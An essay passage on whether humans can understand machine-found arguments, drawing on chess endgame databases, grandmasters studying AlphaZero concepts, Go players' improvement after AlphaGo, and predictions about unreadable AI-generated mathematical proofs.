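Chess is a good place to look for sound arguments that humans can't understand. For endings with few pieces, a program can list every checkmate and work backwards to all the positions that lead to one by force. The resulting database gives a best move in every position and the number of moves to any forced win. People can verify each move, so a forced win is a sound argument in small steps.

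In 1978 the grandmaster Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook, playing the program Belle, which used such a database to defend perfectly. The starting position was a win in 31 moves, but Browne could not win within the 50 that the rules allow. He studied the ending and tried again from another 31-move position, this time capturing the rook on move 50, as Rubery recounts in *MARK RUBERY CHESS*, a newspaper column. So Browne could win this ending once he had studied it. Players now have names for some of the difficult set-ups, such as the "third-rank defence".

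The ending of two bishops against a knight proved harder. Players had long believed the knight could often hold a draw, until Ken Thompson's database showed in 1983 that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) report in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that John Roycroft, whom they considered the world's leading endgame scholar, studied the ending and then took tests on it. He could not master all of it but achieved "at least partial mastery".

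Michie and Hayes-Michie next chose an ending they thought even less accessible, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest wins and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity had awed the others, but some may just not have wanted to spend time on a questionnaire.

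Databases of all seven-piece endings, which a team in Moscow completed in 2012, include a position where checkmate takes 549 moves. Long before that, the chess writer Tim Krabbé looked at a win of more than 200 moves and found the moves incomprehensible. He thought a grandmaster would play such an ending no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

These wins have a short reason in Chaitin's sense, because a short program containing the rules of chess can regenerate the whole database. But a person can't get from the rules to the moves without doing the computation, and nobody has found an intermediate explanation, such as an idea that accounts for thirty moves at once. A short description is therefore not enough for understanding. Nobody knows whether such ideas exist, and few people have looked for them, since these endings hardly ever occur in real games.

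### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, may be a better teacher than a database. AlphaZero's neural network cannot store every position, so it has to rely on patterns. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts in the network, though its training included no human games.

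In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have. They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they compared a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for a simple direction on which the preferred line always scored at least as high. They then tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder because descriptions based on AlphaZero's games were not consistently better than descriptions based on human games.

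Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on some of the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained any of the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

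Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a sensible central square. AlphaZero instead played the bishop to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and retreated it to e3 after the pawn advanced. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's position, although the bishop's detour looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 and losing if it isn't.

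The improvement is encouraging, but the study had just four players, and Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept. They acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped rule this out.

Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, it isn't clear that anyone can say what they learned. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and admit that such descriptions may miss much of it. Of the abilities on Hills's list, the players gained some ability to draw a similar conclusion in a similar case, but perhaps not the ability to explain it. The study also doesn't show whether people could learn the concepts that Schut and colleagues filtered out. Many of those were probably useless or fitted only one position, but any concepts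 that people can't learn would most likely be among them.

### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence from many more people. When the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, its move 37 in the second game astonished commentators. AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. A year later Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a newer version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

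Players then got access to similar programs and improved. *Computers and chess masters* summarises research by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of human moves was fairly stable until early 2017. It then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. Players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the programs, did not improve significantly, which is good evidence that the programs caused the change.

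Some of this improvement could be copying, because human moves have matched the programs' choices much more often since 2017. But players also tried more new moves, and the newer moves tended to be better, so many players seem to have learned something they could apply themselves.

Human go players are still a long way behind the best programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are comparable, the best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600. People have learned part of what these programs can do, but nobody knows how much of the rest they could learn and how much depends on calculation that no concept can replace.

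*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants made ten moves through a network of points and collected a reward for each. Taking the best immediate reward earned at most 2,000 points, while accepting three losses of 50 gave access to rewards of 400 and a total of up to 2,650 points. In groups made up only of people, just one participant in 600 discovered the better strategy, whereas a program found it within five minutes.

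Brinkmann and colleagues put three such programs among the first generation of players in 15 other groups. Each later generation learned by watching players from the one before. In nine of the 15 groups, people in all four later generations used the program's strategy, and in each generation about 30 to 50 per cent of the players could put it into words. But in pilot experiments, strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on. People can hold a strategy like "accept some losses early" in mind as a single chunk, however hard it is to discover, but so far they can't do the same with a 549-move checkmate.

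### Concepts that mathematicians don't have yet

Some mathematicians expect proofs that resemble the longest chess endings. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) predicts that AI systems will soon produce proofs that are "not merely unread but unreadable", too intricate for anyone to understand in a lifetime, because training rewards a proof for passing the checker, whether or not people can read it. This is a good reason to expect the first versions to be unreadable, but a weaker one to expect them to stay that way, given how quickly the Riemann proof became shorter.

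In 2022 the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh imagined a machine called Alephzero that teaches itself the graduate textbooks overnight. Gamburd recounts that Venkatesh wanted to know how the machine would affect people, so he set aside whether it could enter areas of mathematics beyond human comprehension. He observed that machines and concepts "compete for a similar function", since both spare people long calculations. Mathematicians with such a machine might therefore stop using some of their current concepts and develop others. Venkatesh thought that a mathematician of today and one of the near future might find each other "almost mutually unintelligible, at least without a great effort".

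If so, whether people can understand an argument depends partly on when they meet it. Someone who can only reason about one number at a time has no hope of following Boolos's inference, but someone who has the concept of a set can prove it in a page. A proof that today's number theorists can't understand might be routine for their students, who would have grown up with ideas that somebody extracted from it. But if machines do the calculations that concepts once let people avoid, people may have less reason to learn those concepts, and could lose the ability to follow proofs that their teachers understood.

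Peter Sarnak has proposed a test of whether machines need such concepts at all. A prover would be given a conjecture by Srinivasa Ramanujan as he originally stated it, with no outside data or theory, and would have to determine whether it is true. The known proof relies on much later theory, and Sarnak expects the prover to fail. If he is right, machine proofs of deep theorems will probably continue to depend on theories that people can learn. If a prover succeeded without developing anything like a theory, mathematicians would have much more reason to fear that some proofs contain nothing for them to understand.

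More people trying to understand machine proofs would also help. Park proposes "comprehension residencies", paid posts in which mathematicians would study and explain major machine proofs instead of proving new theorems. Their failures could be informative too, especially if several experts with good tools kept getting stuck at the same place.
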